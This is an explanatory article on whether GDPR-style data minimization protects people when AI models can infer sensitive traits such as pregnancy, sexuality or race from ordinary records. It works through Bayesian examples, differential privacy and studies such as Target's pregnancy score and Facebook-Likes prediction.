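# Data minimization when AI models can infer sensitive traits from ordinary data

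## What is data minimization, and what was it meant to prevent?

Data minimization is the rule that an organization should collect and keep only the personal data its purpose requires. It is one of the oldest ideas in privacy law, and Europe, Brazil, Canada and some US states have a version of it. Suppose a grocery chain follows the rule with some care. It runs a loyalty program that offers points and coupons, and for each member it keeps a name, an email address, a card number and a list of what the member bought, where and when. The record has no health field because the chain never asked members about their health. An analyst then gives one member's purchase list to an AI model, which infers that she is probably pregnant.

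The chain left out the sensitive field but still estimated the sensitive fact. This raises the question of how much limiting data collection protects people when software can infer information that nobody collected. Answering it requires specific terms, some of which lawyers and computer scientists use differently.

### The basic terms

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is the European Union's main law on personal data, which it defines as any information relating to "an identified or identifiable" person. This includes a name, a card number that the chain can look up, and the list of groceries attached to that number. Many people, including engineers, wrongly think personal data means only names and identity numbers. In *SoK*, a survey of minimization techniques in machine learning, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) found that many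 privacy studies concentrate on removing openly sensitive data or direct identifiers and overlook less obvious data that the law may still cover.

The definition is under review but looks likely to survive. In October 2026 the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed a position on simplifying the bloc's data rules. That position keeps the current definition and adds wording on when a person counts as identifiable, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament were to begin once it had agreed its own position.

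A controller is the organization that decides why and how personal data is processed. The grocery chain is a controller, but a cloud company that only stores the database on the chain's instructions is not.

A sensitive trait is a fact about a person that law or custom specially protects, such as health, sexuality, religion, ethnicity or politics. European law lists these traits in Article 9 of the GDPR and calls data revealing them special category data. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), the list also includes trade union membership, genetic data and biometric data that identifies someone. The list is closed, so it does not cover other facts a person might want to hide, such as debts. A controller may not process special category data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

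Attribute inference means working out a person's trait from other data about them, as when a model predicts pregnancy from grocery purchases. If the grocery chain writes "pregnancy: 80%" beside a member's name, that score is inferred data, because it comes from analysis and not from the member. The GDPR's definition of personal data is broad enough to cover the score, but how much extra protection it gets is harder to determine and differs between Europe and the United States. The GDPR's drafters knew that companies make predictions. They separately defined profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, and that definition mentions predicting someone's health, interests and movements.

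The inference relies on a proxy, which is a permitted piece of data that correlates with a sensitive trait and so can stand in for it. Buying prenatal vitamins is an obvious proxy for pregnancy, but most proxies are less obvious.

Re-identification, unlike inference, means working out who a nameless record belongs to. Suppose the chain removes names and email addresses and gives the purchase lists to a university. A student who recognizes a neighbor's record from the dates and branches has re-identified it, but may have learned nothing about the neighbor's health. The chain's analyst, by contrast, already knew the member's name and learned something new about her. Removing names therefore does not protect against inferences the chain makes about its own customers. Replacing names with codes, which lawyers call pseudonymization, does not take a record outside the GDPR. Only anonymization does,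 which requires removing or changing enough detail that the record no longer points to a person.

Security researchers, including Staab and colleagues, use "attribute inference attack" to mean a way of recovering parts of the records a model was trained on. That doesn't happen in the grocery case. The analyst supplies the member's record, which may never have been in the model's training data.

### The rule, and the rule beside it

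Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of processing. The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, tells organizations to identify the minimum personal data they need for their purpose and hold only that much. Processing is not necessary if the controller could achieve the same goal by less intrusive means.

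CIPL (2025), a policy center at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, gives the example of a pharmaceutical company running a study related to prostate cancer. The company asked to process the medical records of every active patient at the participating medical centers. Most of those patients did not have prostate cancer, and the French data protection authority refused the request.

How much data is too much therefore depends on the purpose. If the loyalty program only awards a point for every euro spent, the chain needs a card number and a total, and the list of products is excess. If the program also promises coupons to suit each member, the chain can argue that it needs the list. The test in Article 5(1)(c) does not depend on what else someone could learn from the list.

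Minimization depends on the purpose a controller states, so the GDPR has a second rule about purposes. Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later in a way incompatible with them. With safeguards, the GDPR does not treat archiving in the public interest, research or statistics as incompatible. Without purpose limitation, minimization would restrict very little, because a chain that gave its purpose as "improving our business" could justify collecting almost any data field. Purpose limitation is also more directly relevant to the pregnancy prediction than minimization is, because the chain made the prediction by putting data it already had to a new use.

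Neither rule caps the amount of data. CIPL stresses that a single item can be excessive if the purpose does not call for it, and that a very large dataset can be lawful if every part of it serves a legitimate need. CIPL is arguing for a flexible reading that would leave room for AI development, but the text supports it on this narrow point, since Article 5(1)(c) specifies no quantity.

### Where the rule came from

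Limits on reusing personal data came before data minimization. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare on computerized records proposed a five-principle code of fair information practice in its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. Under the code, organizations should not keep secret systems of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how organizations use it, correct it, and stop an organization from using their information for a new purpose without their consent. Organizations should make sure their data is reliable and guard it against misuse.

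None of the five limits how much data an organization may collect. The committee came closest in its detailed recommendations, where it called for deleting data from computer files once it is "no longer timely", letting people contest the need to keep it, and minimizing any extra identifiable data collected for statistics.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, introduced a general limit on collection in its 1980 privacy guidelines. The guidelines state that the collection of personal data should have limits, without specifying them, and that data should be relevant to its purposes. When the OECD (2013) revised the guidelines, it kept all eight original basic principles. The wording closest to today's is in the Council of Europe's *Automatic Processing of Personal Data* (1981), a treaty better known as Convention 108, which requires data to be "adequate, relevant and not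 excessive". The European Union used "not excessive" in its 1995 directive and changed it to "limited to what is necessary" in the GDPR. CIPL considers this more a change of language than of substance.

The American committee reported a persistent public fear that somebody would use the Social Security number to assemble dossiers from fragments of data in widely scattered systems. The shared number would only bring together facts that someone had already recorded, so keeping the systems apart is a sensible defense. It is less clear that separation protects against someone inferring a fact that none of the systems contains.

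### Four ways to restrict the input

An input restriction is any safeguard that works by limiting what data a system receives. Four are common.

The most thorough way to minimize data is not to collect it. A retail chain can leave date of birth off its sign-up form, or record the total of each purchase but not the products bought. No one then has to trust the chain with that information.

Deleting a sensitive field sounds similar to not collecting it, but it happens after the collector already has the data. Suppose the chain's sign-up form once had a box to tick for "expecting a baby", and the chain removes that column before passing the records to its analysts. The analysts don't see the answers, but the chain has already collected them, and a copy may survive in a backup. For Staab and colleagues, the timing determines how much a person must trust the collector: minimizing data on the person's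 own device protects against the collector too, while minimizing it after collection assumes that the collector is honest and competent.

Blurring keeps the field and makes its values less exact. The chain can store an age range instead of an age, "toiletries" instead of the name of a lotion, or the month of a purchase instead of the day. It can also add small random errors to figures, so totals across thousands of members stay roughly right while any one member's entry becomes unreliable.

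The last restriction is on how long data is kept. Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, the storage limitation rule, forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires, with an exception for archives, research and statistics. A chain might erase itemized purchases after 90 days and keep only the points balance. That leaves less history for a later model to use, but it doesn't delete a prediction the chain made on day 30 and saved in another table.

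Staab and colleagues call it naive to measure data minimization by counting the sensitive fields that remain, because such counts ignore correlations between fields. The loyalty record would get the best possible score, since it has no sensitive fields. They consider it more informative to test how well an attacker can reconstruct the original data from what is left, though they concede that nobody can be sure a given test used the best possible attack.

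### The harms the rule was meant to prevent

Arguments for collecting less data often cite five harms: data breaches, resale, use for new purposes, surveillance and discrimination. Some of these harms depend much more than others on what someone can infer from the data.

Of the harms data minimization was meant to prevent, breaches depend least on inference. The OECD lists over-collection and undefined retention periods among the underlying causes of breaches, alongside poor training and outdated security. If a criminal copies a retail chain's loyalty database, members face fraud and fake emails even if no one has ever built a predictive model. The criminal cannot steal data the chain does not hold. A model can make the theft worse by inferring more from the stolen purchase lists, but most of the damage does not require one.

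Much the same goes for resale. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's committee wanted organizations to check that data would stay protected in another system before passing records to it. If a grocer sells a member's record to a data broker, she loses control of it even if the broker never analyzes it. The buyer may still be paying mainly for what it expects to infer from the record.

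Some new uses of the data only require reading the record, while others require inference. If the police ask the chain whether a member was in a certain branch on a certain evening, someone can look up the answer. If the chain decides to send baby advertisements to pregnant members, it has to infer who they are. The same distinction applies to surveillance. Anyone with the record can see where a member spends her Saturdays from the dates and branches, without using a model. Her religion is not in the record, so anyone who wants to know it has to infer it from what she buys and when.

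Discrimination is the harm for which inference matters most. The traditional remedy was to withhold the information, because an employer who does not know that an applicant is pregnant cannot turn her down for it. Leaving the question off the form works only while the employer has no other way to find out, and an employer with her grocery record and a capable model may be able to infer the answer. The employer may also guess wrong and reject an applicant who is not pregnant, and leaving out the question does not protect her either.

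### General-purpose models

Until recently, an inference like this required a model built for that purpose. A retail chain that wanted to predict pregnancy needed examples, perhaps the purchase lists of several thousand shoppers it knew were pregnant and many more it knew were not. A statistician fitted a model to those examples, and that model could predict only pregnancy. Predicting religion required new examples and a new model.

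A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, that does many tasks without separate training for each one. Developers train it on a huge and varied body of material, much of it from the public web. According to CIPL, the model learns statistical relationships between words and other kinds of data, and uses them to make predictions in response to a user's request. The web contains parenting forums, medical advice, product reviews and many shopping lists, so the model can learn links between pregnancy and what pregnant people buy even if no developer set out to teach them. The chain's analyst can paste in a purchase list and ask in ordinary English whether the customer is pregnant, or change a word to ask about religion instead.

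A model's answer may be wrong, but the analyst no longer needs labeled examples or a statistician to get one, and neither does anyone else who obtains the record. General-purpose models also fit poorly with rules that start from a stated purpose. CIPL observes that AI's broad uses make a "main purpose" difficult to define. It adds that AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as search, email or files, often select which data to process. A controller that deploys an agent may be unable to state in advance what data the task needs, let alone what the agent will infer from it.

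## Why can a trait be recovered from data that never states it?

A sensitive trait often changes what a person does, and ordinary records describe what people do. Some pregnant women switch to unscented lotion because strong smells make them feel sick, so a purchase list contains some information about pregnancy even if it has no pregnancy column. Unscented lotion is a weak proxy, since plenty of people who are not pregnant buy it too, but a model can combine many weak proxies into a fairly confident prediction.

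### Copies of a deleted column

If the grocery chain deletes the "expecting a baby" column from its records, weaker evidence that a member is expecting remains in the products she buys, the coupons she uses and perhaps the hours at which she shops. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. Several columns carry overlapping information about one trait, so an analyst can partly rebuild a deleted column from the rest.

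The chain could also delete the proxies, but it would first have to know which columns they are, and some are hard to guess. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) gives the example of ZestFinance, a US lender that looks at whether applicants type in capital letters and how long they spend reading the terms and conditions. Operators of such systems say they do not know why a habit like using capital letters correlates with credit risk.

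Names and addresses are proxies too, and many organizations cannot do without them. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical method that predicts ethnicity from both. It combines the ethnic makeup of a person's census block, a very small area, with how common the surname is in each ethnic group. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* uses a cruder method, guessing that every resident of a block belongs to its majority race. An employer that deletes ethnicity from its files but keeps names and addresses still has the inputs for both methods.

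A retail chain can learn which purchases go with pregnancy without asking any customer about it. Mühlhoff explains the method, which some US retailers had reportedly used by 2012. The chain waits until some customers buy baby products, concludes that they were pregnant in the preceding months, and looks back at what they bought then. The purchase records thus provide both the evidence of pregnancy and the earlier purchases that predict it. A chain that uses a general-purpose model can skip this step.

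### A pregnancy estimate from four purchases

The following calculation for one member of the loyalty program uses invented numbers. Suppose 3% of members are pregnant at any one time. This is the prior, the probability an analyst should assign to her being pregnant before looking at her purchases. As odds, it is 3 to 97, or about 0.031.

Each purchase has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the purchase is among pregnant members than among other members. If 30% of pregnant members and 10% of other members buy unscented lotion, the ratio is 3. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that a member is pregnant are multiplied by each ratio in turn.

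| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | – | 0.031 | 3% |
| Unscented lotion | 3 | 0.093 | 8% |
| Ginger tea | 2 | 0.19 | 16% |
| Magnesium supplement | 4 | 0.74 | 43% |
| Decaffeinated coffee | 2 | 1.48 | 60% |

The four ratios multiply to 48. No single product would reveal much. Even the supplement, the strongest clue, would by itself raise the estimate only from 3% to 11%.

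Counting people gives the same answer. In a program with 10,000 members, 300 are pregnant. Suppose 48 of them, or 16%, bought all four products. The share who did so among the other 9,700 members is 48 times smaller, or about 32 people. So about 80 members bought all four, and 48 of them, or about 60%, are pregnant.

Now suppose the member buys the supplement without showing her card. The remaining ratios multiply to 12, the odds come to 0.37 and the probability falls to about 27%. Withholding one purchase makes a real difference, though the estimate is still nine times the prior. (An analyst who took the gap to mean that she had not bought the supplement would go lower still.)

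Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the purchases are independent both among pregnant members and among the others. Within each group, buying one product must make buying another neither more nor less likely. Real purchases provide overlapping evidence. If the chain sold the tea and the coffee only as a gift pack, the coffee would add nothing to the tea. The remaining three ratios would multiply to 24 and the right estimate would be 43%, so an analyst who multiplied all four would be overconfident. Clues can also strengthen each other. For example, giving up wine and coffee in the same week may be better evidence than the two changes taken separately. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, note that some earlier inference methods assumed independence, which they call "a very strong assumption". A model that estimates the trait from the whole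 record at once does not need this assumption.

Overlap also makes deletion less effective. In the gift-pack case, the tea carries the same information as the coffee, so the estimate stays at 43% unless the chain deletes both from the record.

### The limit on what any model can infer

If the record contains only these four purchases, no model can do better than 60%. The 80 members who bought all four have identical records, so a model cannot distinguish the 48 who are pregnant from the 32 who are not.

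Information theory states this limit in a general form. Write T for the trait, D for the data about the person, B for the model's background knowledge and A for its answer. Mutual information, written I and measured in bits, is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the model computes its answer from D and B alone, then

I(T; A) ≤ I(T; D, B).

Computation cannot add information about a trait beyond what the data and background knowledge together contain, a result known as the data processing inequality.

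A weak model falls well short of the limit because it estimates the likelihood ratios poorly or combines them badly. A stronger model gets closer, but with diminishing gains. Data minimization lowers the limit itself. Without the supplement, even a perfect model reaches only 27%. This holds on average, but not for every person. If a member buys wine every week, deleting the wine from her record would raise the model's estimate for her.

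Minimization shrinks only D, but B also matters a great deal. Jayaraman and Evans measured its effect using Texas hospital records. Their simulated attacker saw patients' records with the ethnicity missing and had to pick out the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. An attacker who had learned the usual patterns from 5,000 other records was right about 62% of the time. With 500 records the figure was 39%, and with 50 it was 24%. When the attacker could also examine the inner workings of a model trained on such data, the figures were 64%, 51% and 50% respectively. Access to the model barely helped the attacker with 5,000 records, but it made up for much of the knowledge that attackers with fewer records lacked.

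Someone who obtains a loyalty record can use a general-purpose model to infer pregnancy from it, even without knowing what pregnant people buy. The retail chain cannot prevent this by collecting less from its own members, because the model learned the patterns elsewhere.

### Why no useful data release can rule out inference

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they could not learn without it. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that, in general, no useful database can meet this standard.

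In Dwork's example, a woman regards her exact height as a secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. The fact that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman reveals little by itself, and the table of averages does not mention her, but anyone who has both can work out her height exactly. This is true whether or not she is in the database, so she could not have protected herself by refusing to take part.

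A useful data release teaches people something they did not know. Whatever they learn could be combined with some piece of outside knowledge, harmless on its own, to reveal a fact about a particular person. Adding noise to the release does not remove this problem if the release remains useful.

The proof shows that such outside knowledge can exist, but not that a real attacker is likely to have it, and the fact about the Lithuanian average is rather contrived. In the loyalty record example, the published finding is that pregnant women buy more of certain products, and the outside knowledge is one woman's shopping list, which is quite ordinary.

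In another of Dwork's examples, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premiums rise. The study harms her whether or not she took part, though it may also help her if the finding persuades her to quit. To prevent the harm completely, the researchers would have to suppress the finding.

### What differential privacy promises

Dalenius's standard, which compared what someone could learn with and without the database, could not be met, so Dwork proposed a weaker one, differential privacy. It compares what someone could learn from a release that used a particular person's record with what they could learn if that record had been different or missing.

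The definition applies to the procedure that produces the release, and the procedure has to involve chance. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible output o,

Pr(M(D) = o) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) = o).

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any output at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 0, no one's record affects the output, so the output is useless.

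Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain differential privacy with a count of 52-year-old women. The count is 523 with one respondent, Jessie, and 522 without her. If an agency publishes exact counts, someone who knows about everyone else can tell whether Jessie is included. If it adds a suitable random error, either dataset could have produced the published figure, so the figure is weak evidence about her. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy* stresses that the guarantee holds for any individual and any dataset, so it also covers people with very unusual details.

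Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) conclude in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a published result, but not what someone can learn by association. In their example, a woman named Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. The limit applies to the effect of Ada's answer, but Byron's answer is also evidence about her genes. The result can therefore depend on her health through both records, and the effect can be up to twice as large.

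Adding noise to published counts barely changes a pattern that holds across thousands of people. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) demonstrates this with two noisy counts. Suppose a chain has a million members, of whom 8,000 bought all four products, and 4,800 of those buyers were pregnant. The chain publishes both counts with noise added. At ε = 0.1 for each count, the standard method adds a random error of about 10 on average. This hides any one member's contribution, but dividing the noisy counts still gives almost exactly 60%, and anyone can use that figure to estimate how likely another woman with the same shopping list is to be pregnant.

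Jayaraman and Evans found the same in practice. They trained models with differential privacy at ε = 1 and repeated their attacks. For Hispanic patients, the success rate stayed within the range of chance variation. In a second dataset, built from census data, 88% of the records the attacker picked out as Asian respondents were correct, up from 85% before. The attack worked about equally well on people whose records had never been in the training data.

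The protection depends heavily on where the noise is added. In all these cases an organization holds accurate records and adds noise to what it releases. The grocery chain could train a pregnancy model this way and then run it on a member's exact purchase list, and differential privacy would not limit what the model inferred about her. She would be protected if her own device randomized the list before sending it. Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2016), in *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, mention RAPPOR, which randomizes each person's data this way. If the whole list went through such a procedure at ε = 1, nothing the chain received could multiply the odds of pregnancy by more than e, about 2.7, so an estimate of 3% could rise to at most 8%. However, the chain could no longer choose coupons that suited her.

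### Is an inference from population patterns a privacy violation?

Researchers disagree about whether learning a trait in this way violates anyone's privacy. The disagreement became public in 2021, when the US Census Bureau was preparing to publish 2020 census figures with differentially private noise. Kenny and colleagues had tested whether the noise stopped people from predicting voters' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses. They found that predictions for about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina were as accurate with the noisy figures as with the older ones, and concluded that the new system might not protect privacy universally.

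Ten specialists, including Bun and Dwork, replied that this was a mistake. They compare the voters to Mr. S., a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that he has a raised risk of cancer, but the research that supports this inference was done before he was born, so it cannot have exposed him. To call the inference a violation, they write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". They add that the prediction about a voter may change if she moves across the country or changes her name. In their view, Kenny and colleagues had shown that the noise left the useful patterns intact, as the Bureau intended.

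Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, wrote a 2016 blog post titled "Statistical inference considered harmful". Researchers who cite the post take McSherry to share this position, although the title sounds like a rebuttal of it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) cites it for the point that a model's builder may be unable to prevent such inferences when they rest on facts about a whole population. Tschantz and colleagues credit McSherry with distinguishing "secrets about you" from "secrets from you". A person can keep "secrets from you" by withholding data, and differential privacy protects only those secrets.

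Shokri and colleagues describe a case in which researchers inferred patients' genetic traits from a model that recommends doses of a medicine. The inferences were only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for other people. Almost all of the accuracy came from a fact about how genes affect dosage, and leaving any one patient out of the study would not have changed that fact.

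Part of the disagreement is over the word "privacy". Kifer and colleagues use it in the ordinary sense, to mean a person's control over information about herself, and use "confidentiality" to mean an organization's duty not to disclose what it has collected. They note that computer scientists often write "privacy" when they mean confidentiality. On that reading, Bun and colleagues are right about the census, because the Bureau owed its respondents confidentiality, and a prediction that works equally well for people who never answered does not breach it.

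Mühlhoff says an organization violates a person's "predictive privacy" if it uses many other people's data to predict sensitive information about her, against her will or without her knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect someone's well-being or freedom. This holds even if the prediction is wrong or no human sees it. Mühlhoff also objects to a step that the smoking example passes over. Statistics can support the claim that a person might be pregnant, with a certain probability, but a company that acts on that probability treats her as if she were pregnant. Mühlhoff calls this difference the "prediction gap".

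Jayaraman and Evans take a middle position. They agree that researchers should distinguish a leak of someone's record from an inference about a population, because the remedies differ. But they observe that the source of an inference makes no difference to a person the inference harms. They also regard a model as a privacy risk if it spreads patterns that were not already public.

The pregnancy estimate shows a weakness in each view. The likelihood ratios come from other shoppers, and learning them violates nobody's privacy in the sense Bun and colleagues use. But the shopping list comes from the member herself. In McSherry's terms, her pregnancy is a secret about her, while the supplement purchase is a secret that came from her, and she could cut the estimate from 60% to 27% by withholding it. The smoking example leaves this out because it begins with someone who already knows that Mr. S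 smokes. The defense of statistical inference shows that the chain may learn what pregnant people buy, but it does not settle whether the chain may apply that knowledge to a list she handed over to get coupons.

Under Mühlhoff's definition, the chain does not violate anyone's predictive privacy if it computes the score but never acts on it. If it sends baby advertisements to all 80 members who made the four purchases, and their families see them, it may violate the predictive privacy of all 80, including the 32 who are not pregnant. That fits the intuition that a wrong guess can also hurt. But the definition covers too much. A doctor who estimates an unconscious patient's risk of a heart attack from studies of other people, and treats the patient accordingly, also makes a sensitive prediction without the patient's knowledge. Few people would call that a violation, so whether a prediction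 violates privacy must also depend on its purpose.

Acs and colleagues, writing about the release of anonymized datasets, come closer to this by asking whether an inference draws on one person's record or on a large population's, and separately whether someone could use it to discriminate or do serious harm. The likelihood ratios draw on thousands of shoppers, so Acs and colleagues would not call releasing them a privacy breach. They would still have an ethics committee review the release beforehand, because an employer could use the ratios to turn down an applicant.

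## What did studies before language models find, and how often were they wrong?

The best-known studies of attribute inference appeared between 2012 and 2022. Each used models built to predict a particular trait, so the results do not show what a general-purpose model can infer today, or how often it errs. People still rely on these studies. For example, Solove's *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) argues that AI inferences undermine many privacy laws and takes much of its evidence from this period, beginning with a story about a retailer and a pregnant teenager.

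### Target's pregnancy score

The retailer was Target, a US chain. Duhigg (2012), in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, reported that its marketers wanted to reach women in their second trimester, before competitors learned of the birth from public records. They asked a company statistician, Andrew Pole, to identify them.

Pole studied what women on Target's baby-shower registry, who had volunteered their due dates, bought as those dates approached. The women bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Pole combined about 25 products into a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. He then ran the model on every regular female shopper in Target's database and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

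Duhigg's article does not report how many of the shoppers predicted to be pregnant actually were. The only probability it gives, an 87% chance that a shopper called Jenny Ward is pregnant, comes from an employee's hypothetical example.

About a year after Pole built the model, a man complained to the manager of a Target outside Minneapolis that his daughter, who was still in high school, was getting coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager phoned a few days later to apologize again, the father said he had learned that his daughter was due in August. Duhigg heard this from an employee who took part in the conversation. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccurate information, but would not identify the errors.

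Even if the conversation happened as described, nobody has shown that the model picked out the daughter. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who founded the conference where Pole had presented the work. Target hid its baby advertisements among unrelated ones, so a mailing that came from the model should not have drawn the father's attention. This argument is weakened by Duhigg's account, in which Target began putting advertisements for lawn mowers next to those for diapers only after it learned that some women reacted badly. The daughter's coupons may have come earlier.

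Piatetsky also quotes Kaiser Fung, who thinks Target mixed its offers because it knew many coupon books would go to women who were not pregnant. A mailing to tens of thousands of women would probably reach at least one pregnant teenager even if the model was often wrong, so the anecdote is weak evidence that the model was accurate.

### Facebook Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel published a much better documented test the following year, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). They studied 58,466 US volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles through an app called myPersonality. They used the volunteers' Likes (the pages, products and musicians they had publicly marked as liking), which averaged 170 per person.

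The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a person had liked something. They compressed the columns into 100 summary variables, or 30 for traits known for fewer people, and fitted a regression to predict each trait from those variables. They tested each model on people whose data had not been used to fit it.

The researchers labeled sexuality using the "Interested in" field on profiles, and by that measure they labeled 4.3% of the men as gay. They also took politics and religion from profiles, took drug use from a survey of 856 people, and assigned ethnicity by looking at profile pictures.

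The models scored 95% at distinguishing African American from white users, 88% for gay and straight men, 75% for lesbian and straight women, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. Drug use was harder to predict, at 65%.

Deleting the most obvious Likes would not have helped much. Fewer than 5% of the users labeled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The predictions relied on popular Likes that each revealed a little, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Some Likes had no apparent connection to the trait they predicted. Liking curly fries, for example, predicted high intelligence. Even one randomly chosen Like gave better predictions than guessing, and each additional Like improved them by less. Kosinski and colleagues expected purchase histories to be similarly revealing but did not test any.

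### What a score of 88% means

The 88% for gay men does not mean that the model labeled 88% of men correctly. It is an AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose someone picks one gay man and one straight man at random and the model gives each a score. The AUC is the probability that the gay man gets the higher score:

AUC = Pr(score of a random person with the trait > score of a random person without it),

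with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 50%.

Each of these pairs contains exactly one gay man, and the model only has to rank the two. A company or government looking for gay men in a whole population has no such pairs, so it has to choose a cutoff and label everyone who scores above it. The number of mistakes depends on the cutoff and on how common the trait is, neither of which affects the AUC.

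The AUC figures are easy to misread as accuracy rates. Kosinski and colleagues define AUC but also describe their results as the share of "cases" the model got right. Solove cites the same results as 65% accuracy for drug use and says the model identified people's party correctly 85% of the time.

A test can be right about most people and still be wrong about most of those it flags, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5% of people have a trait, and a test flags 90% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the people who don't (its specificity). Among 1,000 people, 50 have the trait, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who don't have it. Of the 140 people flagged, 45, or 32%, have the trait.

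The test labels 900 of the 1,000 people correctly, but about two-thirds of the people it flags don't have the trait. A flag, like a grocery purchase, is only a clue. Its likelihood ratio is 9 (90% divided by 10%), which means that people with the trait are nine times as likely to be flagged as people without it.

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, make this calculation for sexual orientation. If 4% of adults are gay and a classifier has the same 90% rates, only 27% of the people it labels gay are gay. Even if a classifier identified every gay person, it would have to classify about 96% of straight people correctly before most of the people it labeled gay were gay.

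### Sexual orientation from photographs

Gelman and colleagues were responding partly to a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used 35,326 photographs from a US dating website. Software designed to recognize the same person in different pictures converted each face into a list of numbers, and a classifier learned to separate gay from straight users. The AUC was 81% for men and 71% for women with one photograph of each person, and 91% and 83% with five. Human judges did little better than chance. The study covered only white people who described themselves as gay or straight.

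In a reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* works out what an AUC of 91% would mean for a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay:

| Men with the highest scores | Gay men among them | Share of flags that are right | Share of the 70 gay men found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 47% | 67% |
| 30 | 23 | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 13% |

Picking men at random would find a gay man 7% of the time. The base-rate objection therefore applies strongly to someone who wants to find most of the gay men in a population, but much less to someone who needs only a few names and does not mind missing the rest.

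Critics also disputed what the model had detected. Wang and Kosinski thought face shape was important and suggested that hormones before birth might explain it. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, proposed grooming and camera angle instead. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore makeup, glasses and beards. If one of two women was a lesbian and the other was straight, a person who knew only whether each wore eyeshadow could pick out the lesbian 63% of the time. Answers to seven yes-or-no questions, mostly about appearance, raised this to 70%, about as accurate as the model was with one photograph. Camera angle can also change how a face looks, since a selfie taken from below makes the jaw look larger.

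Kosinski and Wang answer that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% for men and over 60% for women. They add that grooming cues would still threaten privacy because people make many grooming choices unconsciously.

Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) gives each side some support. On a new set of dating photographs, the models still predicted sexual orientation after Leuner controlled for facial hair and eyewear, and head pose did not correlate with sexual orientation, which counts against the camera-angle explanation. But a model also made successful predictions from pictures so blurred that they showed little more than the main colors of the face and background, which do not reveal jaw shape.

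The source of the signal matters for privacy mainly because it affects where the model would work. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from photographs on social media, but only 52% when the men's friends had posted them. Gelman and colleagues point out that the dating-site users wanted others to know their orientation. People who are hiding theirs may send fewer signals, and they have the most to lose from a correct guess. The dating-site study could not include them because its labels came from what users had disclosed.

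### Race from X-rays

Patients have much less control over what a medical image reveals. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The AUC was 91% to 99% for X-rays, 87% to 96% for chest CT scans and 81% for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from such images.

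The researchers looked for a proxy that could explain the result and found none. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 55%, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 61%. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 65%. The information was spread across the image, and a ninth of a chest X-ray was usually almost as useful as the whole. Blurring lowered the AUC to between 64% and 72%, and adding noise lowered it to between 74% and 80%. Even images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance.

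Data minimization doesn't help much here. A hospital cannot delete the part of the X-ray that reveals race if no one knows which part that is, and it needs the image to treat the patient. Blurring the image enough to hide race would probably make it useless for diagnosis.

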